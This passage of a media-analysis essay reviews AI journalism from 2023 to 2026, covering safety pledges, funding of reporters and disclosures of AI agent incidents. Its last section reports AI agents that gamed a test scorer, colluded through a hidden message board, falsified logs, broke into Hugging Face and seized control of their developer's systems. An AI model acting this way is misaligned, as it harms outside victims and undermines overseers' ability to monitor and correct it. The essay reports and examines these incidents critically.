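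Journalists had shared that belief, and could have corrected it by reading the footnote at any time after October 2024. A story then, headlined "Anthropic may lower its safeguards if rivals do", would have made the events of February 2026 much less surprising. Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models nine months after dropping the pledge.

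### How far the five questions got

Reporters did their best work on whether the companies kept their promises. In 2020 they had asked this almost only about OpenAI, but by 2026 they had also asked it about Google and Anthropic. The question suited reporters because a promise has a date and a text, which they could compare with what the company later did. This kind of coverage also favored companies that promised little, because they had fewer promises to break.

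Reporters covering tests and incidents mostly found out how long the testing took and how the testers felt about it. The chatbot lawsuits were an exception because they revealed what a model had done to particular people. Reporters had no comparable details about models acting on their own until after June 2026, when agent incidents that provided them became public.

Coverage remained weakest on the plan for controlling future systems, even though the people behind it were in the news for weeks. The Superalignment team expected that people would be unable to check the work of a much smarter AI and would need other AI systems to help. In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weak model, about as good as GPT-2, supervised GPT-4. The stronger model learned to do better than its supervisor but still fell well short of its full ability. An ordinary reader can understand that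 result, and it leaves an obvious worry about what happens when the stronger model does not cooperate. Kahn gave the result one sentence. Most readers learned that the team's leaders had resigned, but not what they had been trying to do.

The fight at OpenAI showed who decides there better than any document did. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but that power lasted only until the staff threatened to leave. Under Anthropic's new framework, the chief executive and one other officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is good enough, and then inform the board. The board and a separate trust have to approve only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies are already creating. CNN's story about the dropped pledge did not mention any of this, although it is probably the most useful page in the policy for a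 reader who wants to know who could still stop the company from going ahead.

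## Sources, money and staffing behind the coverage, 2023 to 2026

The footnote that weakened Anthropic's pause pledge was public, and finding it took only a free afternoon and a reason to read to the end. People who study or practise AI journalism offer several explanations for why such work is rare: reporters hear mostly from the companies, there are too few reporters, and news organisations take money from people with a stake in the story. Each explanation has some merit, but there is less evidence for them than the people who repeat them tend to assume.

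### Whom The New York Times quoted

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, and the other 33% worked in government, universities, campaign groups or elsewhere. Of all the people mentioned, quoted or not, 61% worked in the industry and 3.5% worked for civil society organisations.

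Barakat also found that the newspaper called company staff "AI experts" but described a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert". One article gave a single sentence to warnings from civil society groups and universities, and named no one from them. These examples suggest that the newspaper treated company staff as the normal authorities on AI and everyone else as commentators.

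The 67% is a weaker finding than it looks, because it covers one newspaper for one quarter and Barakat does not give the number of articles. The sample also seems to have been loosely chosen, since one of the articles she discusses is about a judge dismissing a lawsuit by the social network X against a group that studies hate speech. The companies were also often the subject of the news. In those three months Elon Musk sued OpenAI, and OpenAI published the summary of the lawyers' review of Sam Altman's firing. A good article on either event would have quoted someone from the industry.

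The category also puts an executive announcing a model together with an engineer complaining that the company rushed its tests, because both work in commercial technology. It would be more useful to know how many articles about a model's abilities or dangers quoted someone who had seen the evidence and had nothing to gain. Earlier studies came closer to this when they found that coverage was more favourable if it quoted only people with a stake in a product. Barakat thinks her result is probably typical of mainstream outlets. It may be, but she studied only one newspaper, which is not enough to show that.

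### Taking builders at their word

Reporters disagree about how far to trust the industry people they quote. Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter on AI and Silicon Valley culture, thinks more reporters should live near the companies they cover. "You wouldn't cover the White House from San Francisco," she says in The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* She also thinks reporters should accept that founders and engineers mean what they say. She argues, for example, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may be wrong in his warning about white-collar jobs, but that he believes it and did not make it up to sell anything.

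Ed Zitron, who writes and podcasts about the technology industry and also works in public relations, disagrees. He says AI companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you", and that the best reporting looks past their marketing. He advises reporters not to make friends with the stars, a rule he takes from a film about rock journalism.

Reporters can resolve much of this disagreement by treating sincerity and accuracy as separate questions. Amodei's belief in his forecast matters in a story about his motives, but it is not evidence of how many jobs will be lost. Zitron is right that companies profit from impressive claims, but a claim can be true even when the company has a motive to mislead. A reporter who treated everything as marketing would also miss damaging admissions, such as Anthropic's about its biological tests.

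Taking people at their word also requires quoting them accurately. Sun has Amodei saying that half of white-collar jobs are going to disappear by 2030. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Sun's version is a much stronger claim because it drops "entry-level" and presents a possibility as a certainty.

Access to AI companies has produced good journalism, such as Karen Hao's 2020 profile of OpenAI and TIME's interview with Anthropic about its dropped pledge. But companies can withdraw that access. Hao says OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after the profile came out. Such a refusal is harder on a reporter who regularly needs comment from OpenAI than on a magazine writer.

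Another drawback is that reporters learn things they cannot attribute to anyone. Kevin Roose covered AI for The New York Times from San Francisco until September 2026. In his last column, which appeared in Spanish as Infobae's *El mundo está hablando de los peligros de la IA* (2026), he wrote that many researchers had told him privately that a worldwide slowdown was necessary to avoid catastrophe, though few had dared to argue for one in public. Zitron's suspicion therefore covers error in only one direction. Some insiders may have understated their fears in public, and a reporter could learn this only by knowing them.

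Cade Metz, who covers AI for The New York Times and lives in San Francisco, recommends that reporters travel. He told The Objective that many reporters on the Silicon Valley beat miss how differently people see AI in places such as Toronto, Europe and China.

### About 20 full-time reporters

When ChatGPT came out, Metz was by his own account essentially the only reporter at the Times covering this kind of AI. Shakeel Hashim estimated that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. This is the best-known figure for the whole profession, and it comes from *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an early 2025 post by a new employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, where Hashim also worked. Tarbell is a nonprofit that trains reporters and pays their salaries in other organizations' newsrooms.

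The post gives no method, so readers cannot tell whether Hashim counted trade journalists or reporters who write in Chinese or Japanese. The estimate leaves out Tarbell's own fellows, who numbered 16 in the 2025 class alone. The post also invited applications for the fellowship, so its author had a reason to make the field look empty. Even if the figure was right in early 2025, it was out of date by the end of 2026, because AI was one of the few beats newsrooms were trying to expand.

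Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long newsletter on AI, had the opposite impression. In a November 2025 review reproduced in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a grants database, he wrote that tech reporting was growing every day, that he never had trouble finding material, and that he was unsure whether people who wanted to do this work needed fellowships. He and Hashim could both be right, because thousands of articles about AI can appear in a month even if no reporter spends that month covering a single developer.

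Metz says AI has become part of everyone's beat, as the internet did in the 1990s. That helps reporters cover present harms, since a court reporter knows how to read a lawsuit and a health reporter can judge a diagnostic tool. It helps less with a safety framework, which belongs to no traditional beat and makes little sense to someone who has not read the previous version.

Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, complains in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that reporters rarely return to ask whether a product worked, whether people adopted it, and what it cost them. By the time anyone could answer, another company has released something. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, adds that journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

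These are informed impressions, and Straight Arrow gives no count of follow-up stories. The press has a mixed record of following up on the developers. Vox followed up on OpenAI's exit agreements and Fortune on its promise of computing power, but the Q* story spread much further than the doubts about it. Reporters who followed up successfully usually had a document or a dated promise to check, which a claim that a model is "the most capable yet" doesn't give them.

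Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic suggests in the same article that a healthy press should focus on what is possible now rather than on hypotheticals. That would be a good rule for product reviews, but applied strictly it would stop reporters from asking whether a developer's plan for controlling its future systems could work, the question they have neglected most.

The AI companies may also be making the staffing problem worse, because many people now read an AI summary of the news and never visit the site that reported it. A 2025 industry report cited in the Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) found that AI search tools send publishers about 96% less traffic than an ordinary Google search. According to The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm*, Google's referrals to publishers worldwide fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, and Business Insider cut 21% of its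 staff after what it called extreme traffic drops. A newsroom that is cutting staff is unlikely to give a reporter a month to read system cards. AI is not the only cause, since newspapers were losing money long before ChatGPT.

### Paid by OpenAI, or suing it

AI developers train their models on a great deal of journalism, and some publishers have sold OpenAI permission to use their articles. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a deal worth up to $250 million over five years, according to The Contrarian, and Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, gets about $13 million a year for three years. The Atlantic, Vox Media, the Associated Press and the Financial Times have deals too, mostly on undisclosed terms. By May 2025, several dozen publishers had agreements with OpenAI or the AI search company Perplexity, according to the Tow Center. One executive the center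 interviewed thought such a deal "could be free money", while another interviewee called this a really scary moment for journalism.

The New York Times instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and later sued Perplexity. The OpenAI case has led to a long fight over ChatGPT users' conversations, which the newspapers' experts want to search to see how often people ask about the news. Only the Times's lawyers and expert analysts may see the conversations, with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, so the reporters who cover OpenAI can't use them.

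The Contrarian argues that the deals make newsrooms dependent on the industry they cover, so criticising it becomes dangerous. The worry is reasonable, but the article doesn't name a story that any outlet softened or dropped. A critic of the Times could make the reverse accusation, that a newspaper seeking damages from OpenAI has a reason to make the company look bad.

Some investigations of OpenAI count against both suspicions. The Financial Times had been taking OpenAI's money for about a year when it published its report on the company's hurried safety tests. Vox Media announced its deal less than two weeks after Vox published Piper's story on the exit agreements, so the two must have been under way at about the same time. The Times sued OpenAI a few days before the quarter in which Barakat found that industry voices dominated the newspaper's coverage. These few examples cannot rule out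 a subtler effect, such as an editor never assigning an awkward story. Detecting that would require comparing outlets before and after their deals with outlets that had neither a deal nor a lawsuit, on events that all of them covered. The Tow Center's 34 interviews do not help here, because they were about business relations.

The usual remedy is disclosure. Roose's last column carried the standard notice that the Times is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity and that the companies deny the claims. He included it even though the column praised Altman, among others, for supporting Amodei's call for a slowdown. But the notice doesn't mention that the Times has licensed its articles since May 2025 to Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, which readers of a column about Anthropic's chief executive might also want to know.

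Developers fund journalism programmes as well as buying news content. OpenAI and Microsoft paid for a $10 million programme at a Philadelphia nonprofit, beginning with five metropolitan news organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). OpenAI renewed another grant of more than $5 million in July 2026, according to the American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026). These programmes help newsrooms use AI but do not pay for investigations of it. Until recently, Tarbell was the main group offering to fund such investigations on a large scale.

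### The NBC story

On 10 October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, accused OpenAI on X of intimidating its critics. Encode had worked on California's law on advanced AI. OpenAI had sent it a subpoena, a legal demand for information, asking about its funders and any contact with Musk. Calvin alleged that OpenAI was using its court battle with Musk as a pretext, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). He said Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied the allegations and said the subpoenas were about preserving evidence for the Musk case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. But Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't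 seem great".

Five days later, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas they considered far too broad. The report made it much harder to see Calvin's complaint as isolated.

Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not the reporting itself. Tarbell paid the reporter's salary through a fellowship. One of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 pause letter and was one of the groups in NBC's story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

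OpenAI was right that readers should have known who paid the reporter. The same complaint would be fair if one of OpenAI's funders had paid a reporter to write about its enemies. But the complaint did not rebut the story. OpenAI had not denied sending the subpoenas, and anyone can read them and judge whether they were too broad, regardless of who paid the reporter.

### Where Tarbell's money comes from

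Manifund's database records $26 million in grants to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026. Four funders gave nearly all of it.

| Funder | Grants | Share | Connection to the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $23.1 million | 89% | Set up to manage the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and Cari Tuna |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8% | Led Anthropic's first large funding round and co-founded the Future of Life Institute |
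| EA Infrastructure Fund | $0.6 million | 2% | Supports the effective altruism movement |
| Future of Life Institute | $0.15 million | 1% | Appears in NBC's story as a critic of OpenAI |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The shares in the table are approximate. The database's list of Tarbell's biggest funders leaves out another funder, Longview Philanthropy. *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, an article in the hostile newsletter amuse on X, says that Tarbell lists Longview among donors of $1 million or more. The newsletter also dates Coefficient's largest grant, of $16.8 million, to February 2026. NBC published before then, when the Future of Life Institute's share was therefore larger, though still small.

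OpenAI picked the funder with the most obvious connection to the story, but Open Philanthropy was the more important one, and it had attracted similar scrutiny before. In 2023, as Tani recounts, Politico reported that the foundation had "effectively created" an institute that paid for fellows working on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. As in the newsrooms, an understaffed office got a capable young person for free, through an organisation whose funder thinks AI may be catastrophic. Politico's critical stories bothered the foundation, which hired experienced political press officers and, in late 2025, changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

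Politico also has a connection to disclose, because its owner, Axel Springer, signed a deal with OpenAI in December 2023. Its story about the Senate fellows came out two months earlier, so the deal can't have prompted it, although negotiations may already have begun.

### What a firewall covers

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that the center keeps its funding strictly separate from its fellows' work and never directs assignments or angles. He called it telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media said the fellows answered to editors at those outlets. Coefficient also denied any role in coverage. Its director of communications had been executive editor of TIME, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows.

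Outlets have publicly supported the claim. *Introducing Dan Kagan-Kans*, published in the newsletter *Understanding AI*, said that Tarbell's funders believe AI threatens human existence and that Tarbell had never tried to influence the newsletter's stories. The editor is not neutral, because he benefits from the fellowship, but he named the funders and explained why readers might care. That is more informative than saying only that a reporter is a Tarbell fellow, which would mean nothing to most readers.

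A firewall protects a story from funders once someone has decided to write it, but it cannot remove the influence funders have through choosing which reporters to pay for. If a rich donor paid for two dozen reporters to cover fishing, newspapers would carry more news about fishing, even if every reporter wrote freely. Tarbell says it selects fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, not their ideology. Yet according to the early 2025 post about its work, grantmakers value an additional AI journalist more than an additional AI policy researcher or safety scientist. The same post warns applicants that journalism is not for people who only want to broadcast conclusions. It seems fair to take both statements seriously. The funders are paying for attention to a subject, and they probably expect honest attention to help their cause.

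The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found many about safety and regulation, along with some positive stories. It also lists articles on chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the electricity used by data centres. Most of these are present harms that reporters with no connection to Tarbell also cover often. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so its review cannot show that the funding tilted the coverage. It also reported that NBC announced large layoffs a month after taking on a fellow whose salary it did not pay.

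Tani was uneasy for a different reason. He thought the fellows had produced legitimate scoops, some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accepted their editorial independence. But with trust in the media at a record low, he suggested that editors think twice before taking in journalists paid by an organisation with a view on the story. His employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of that person's work. When he asked an expert on nonprofit media ethics to comment, the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

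Such ties are common because foundations fund so much journalism. They have given $11 billion to nonprofit news organisations worldwide since 2009, according to Columbia Journalism Review. If editors refused every funder with opinions, they would have very few left. Tarbell is different because so much of its money comes from one source, and because that source has a financial history with one of the companies its fellows cover.

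### The dispute in 2026

Tarbell grew quickly after the NBC affair. In October 2026 it promised $10 million to newsrooms and reporting projects by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reported that the money could pay for whole reporting teams. The center had committed only about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The first grants went to National Public Radio, which received $480,000 for a video podcast by Roose and Casey Newton and $250,000 for a desk covering power and influence.

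This would be the best-funded attempt yet to pay for deep reporting on AI developers, one of the fund's stated priorities. Crosson now describes one firewall between donors and the center and another between the center and newsrooms. Tarbell names donors of more than $10,000 and asks its partners to disclose its support.

Partners have not always done so. In August, Briceno (2026), in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, reported for Fox News that TIME and The Verge were not telling readers who funded their AI reporters. The criticism was fair, though the Murdoch family, which controls Fox News, also controls News Corp, which has received money from OpenAI. The next month, Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, emphasized the link to Anthropic in the Washington Examiner. By then, OpenAI's complaint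 about a nonprofit critic had grown into a broader claim that money from one developer's investors was funding negative coverage of its competitors.

The biggest test of the claim came in November and involved Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models. On 29 October The New York Times broke a story about Chinese spying that put pressure on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 9 November Hashim called for Huang's resignation in *Transformer*, the publication he edits for Tarbell. The next day four Tarbell fellows published articles about the affair in The Verge, USA Today, The Dispatch and the South China Morning Post. The amuse newsletter describes this as a campaign, and notes that Anthropic and Nvidia were on opposite sides over selling chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reappointed him on 23 November.

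The timing is weak evidence, because none of the six reporters on the original Times story came from Tarbell, and people whose job is to cover AI can be expected to write about a scandal at the company that supplies it. The newsletter makes a smaller point that is better supported. Two of the fellows quoted the same expert, whose foundation shares two funders with Tarbell, and readers of those articles had no easy way to know about the shared funding. The newsletter also objects that Tarbell counts policy change as a measure of success, and concludes that the center is a lobbying operation. But the Pulitzer Center, a long-established funder of journalism, now requires each of its AI fellows to write a plan for the impact of their work.

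The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accused large technology companies of capturing the media through grants and of pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives". The center's nine new fellows will investigate data centres and other infrastructure, government use of AI, and surveillance, topics that mostly involve present harms. Critics who find the coverage too alarmed and critics who find it too trusting now both blame its funders, but neither group has shown that a funder changed a story.

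The dispute extended to Jasmine Sun in the same month. On 17 November the Times announced that it had hired her to write about AI for its opinion section. The next day, when Anthropic priced its initial public offering, the newspaper published her essay about a year of conversations with the company's employees. The website ZeroHedge then reported that she had received $50,000 earlier in 2026 from a residency at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that owns Anthropic shares. The network's shares were worth more than $55 million on the first day of trading, according to 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the allegations.

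The essay did not mention the residency. Omidyar said its resident reporters have full editorial freedom, and Crosson said Tarbell had paid only for Sun's earlier article about data centres, which disclosed the grant. There is no direct evidence that anyone interfered with what Sun wrote, and her belief that reporters should take builders at their word may well predate the funding. But readers of an essay on whether Anthropic's staff are sincere had particular reason to want to know who had supported its author, and the Times could have told them in one sentence, as it already does about its lawsuits.

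## How unauthorised actions by AI agents became public in 2026

An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, which lets it work through a long task without a person approving each step. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that their agents had accessed other organisations' computer systems without permission. Reporters who had relied on unnamed staff to describe rushed safety tests now had dated events, victims who could give their own accounts and, in one case, excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. But the full records were on the developers' computers, so newspapers were rarely the first to learn of an incident.

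### Who told the public

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Public knew | Who disclosed it | What reporters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Break-in on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The limits OpenAI set on outside investigators |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Probably late July | 30 July | Anthropic | – |
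| Outside systems (Meta) | – | – | By 26 August | Meta | – |
| Three companies (Google) | – | – | – | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | The disclosure itself |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 10 September | – | OpenAI, to the Australian government | – |
| US government sites (OpenAI) | – | – | September | OpenAI | – |
| US government sites (Anthropic) | 18 July for one of them | Late September | 9 October | Philadelphia police, then Anthropic | News of a federal reporting rule |

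Dashes mark missing dates or details. A newspaper was clearly the first to report the incident in only one case. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's agents had entered three companies' systems, and Google then confirmed it.

Several of the other disclosures followed from one victim's announcement. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download, reported a break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. That led Anthropic to review its old test records, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. If Anthropic learned of the breaches through this review, it had missed the earliest one for about three months.

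Meta made a similar admission in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered Meta and Anthropic in a single sentence. It reported that Meta's models had hacked real systems during testing, but not whose systems or when.

Reporters also had a lead from May, when METR published a study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments or trying to hide what they had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reminded readers of the study in late July, after an incident with a named victim had made the subject news.

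### What 84 days can mean

An OpenAI agent gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September.

The 84 days are counted from when the agent got in, so they include the time OpenAI took to notice as well as the time it then took to tell. A headline about an 84-day silence would therefore go beyond this evidence. Knowing and waiting to tell is a more serious charge than slow detection, which suggests poor monitoring.

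OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, 33 days after the Medicare access, so the other 51 days fell while it was already investigating what its agents had done. On 28 July it said it had found a few more cases of agents using exposed login details on other services, but nothing else as severe as Hugging Face. Either OpenAI had not yet found the Medicare access, or it had and did not consider it as severe. The most useful fact a reporter could get from OpenAI is the date an employee first learned of the access.

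### The first accounts of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in as a worried customer, asking on 17 July whether OpenAI's data had been affected. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts this exchange in Fortune. Two days later, one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools raised an alert. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, that was how OpenAI discovered its own agents were responsible.

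In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". The company had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The statement did not mention that OpenAI staff had seen agents misusing its systems in May and June.

Newspapers had little information beyond this statement and Hugging Face's own findings, and most adopted OpenAI's explanation. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), a Georgetown University researcher compared the agents to a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. The Decoder also wrote that the agents had gone to steal solutions. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers, and claimed in a subheading that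 the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

The Korea Times also quoted Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected that talk of an AI acting on its own draws some of the criticism away from OpenAI, because people had decided to switch the safeguards off. He was right about that decision, but his claim that the AI had followed specific instructions turned out to be wrong on the most important point. OpenAI had told the agents to attack particular test software in a particular way, but had not told them to attack another company.

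Many headlines used the word "rogue", which is fair if it means that the agents went beyond their instructions. But the agents were trying to pass a test, so the word misleads readers who take it to mean that the agents had turned against people or wanted to be free.

### What the investigators found in August

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. Its account of the attack differs from the July stories in an important way.

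The test was called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but some of those stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave each other messages. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task without breaking into anything.

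So the agents already had the answers, but some had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the string and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and the break-in at Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got the string.

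To use the Georgetown comparison, the student already had the answer key and broke into the teacher's house to learn how the teacher catches cheats. If agents only want answers, a developer can hide the answers better. But if they also study the checks on their work, the developer has to ask whether they can fool its other checks too, and the case for worrying about loss of control is a little stronger.

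"Motive" here means the purpose that appears in the agents' written reasoning, and the evidence for it has weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many far too long for a person to read, so they relied on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although agents running on that model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. The model made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

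The July explanation also had some basis. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists searching for solutions to specific tasks among the agents' other reasons for joining. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but later explains that most agents already had the correct string and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. A reporter who read only as far as the first passage had no reason to change the July story.

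### What newspapers made of the reports

Forlini corrected that story most directly. She wrote that media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, and that METR and Redwood disagreed. She then gave the investigators' own explanation of the agents' goal. Her own magazine had published the earlier version a month before.

Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, in the Business Standard, explained that the agents were looking for ways around the scoring system and had not set out to attack Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) also got this right, and focused on the investigators' dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol. It quoted one investigator, Ajeya Cotra, who felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Mother Jones attributed this to her newsletter rather than the joint report, which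 makes no such estimate.

Although both reports were available, Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* said that the agents had tried to find the solutions online. It also said that they had collaborated through an official tool provided by OpenAI, whereas OpenAI had said that the agents had no such tool for this work and made their own. Mint also reported that attempts to deceive the scorer had not affected the final logs. The investigators had found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts they examined, though all of them looked like small experiments.

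Both Mint and Forlini described a cover-up. The term has some basis, because the agents researched how to alter the records of their own actions. But most readers will picture someone hiding a crime from the police, and Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were nearly always trying to fool software, and they made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which is one reason the investigators could learn so much. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's remedies include relying more on software to monitor its agents.

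Some outlets misreported how many agents used the message board. About 1,200 did, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) said that roughly 700 had found a way to communicate, which leaves out the other 500. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that "thousands" had collaborated on the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but most never found the board.

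A more serious error was the claim in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the agents had hacked through systems for two months "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing". The article is apparently a New York Times story, since it carries that newspaper's notice about its lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report, published the week before, contradicts the claim. One of the company's teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and had also seen agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

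OpenAI says the managers who handled a later security alert in July did not know about the board or grasp its importance. That may be true, but it would still mean that some people at the company saw the problem while others did not hear of it or did not act. The newspaper's mistake, in an otherwise critical article, made OpenAI look unaware of the problem when the evidence pointed to poor judgement and communication. Axios had put the missed warnings in its headline on the day the technical report appeared, and CyberScoop, a security news site, led with the fact that the behaviour had begun in May.

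Axios also reported that between 13 and 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, gained administrator control over part of its systems, and could read 956 stored secrets. Many general readers may have missed this. In some earlier training runs, OpenAI had rewarded models for getting around obstacles by unintended means, which may have taught them the habit. That finding is better evidence of whether OpenAI can control its next models than the details of the break-in at Hugging Face are.

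### The terms of an invited investigation

The Indian Express story was strongest on the conditions OpenAI had set. The investigators could study the records only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. Cotra told the newspaper that they learned about big concepts, such as how the agents organised themselves, only on the last day. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said the investigation had covered "arguably not even the most important parts" of what happened, because it left out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems.

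The newspaper wrote that OpenAI had limited the investigation to a single week. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material came from the last week, so the simplification matters little. Neither this article nor Forlini's mentioned OpenAI's right to remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the engagement, which is a more serious omission. OpenAI used that right to limit the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and to cut some detail about how it had trained the main model. The investigators wrote that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

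In a footnote, they also acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with companies and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They wrote that this concern had affected some judgement calls in the drafting but not their main conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

All of this was in the published report, so a journalist could tell readers how independent the investigation was without a source inside OpenAI. But OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, and when Forlini asked why, she got no answer. The METR and Redwood report gives only the gist, which is that an agent had to use the specified weakness and would fail if it used any other approach. The full wording would show how far the instructions pushed the agents to keep going. A few days before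 the reports came out, the Alabama attorney general's office had sent OpenAI a subpoena, which may eventually produce documents the company did not choose to share.

### A false murder tip and 20 visa forms

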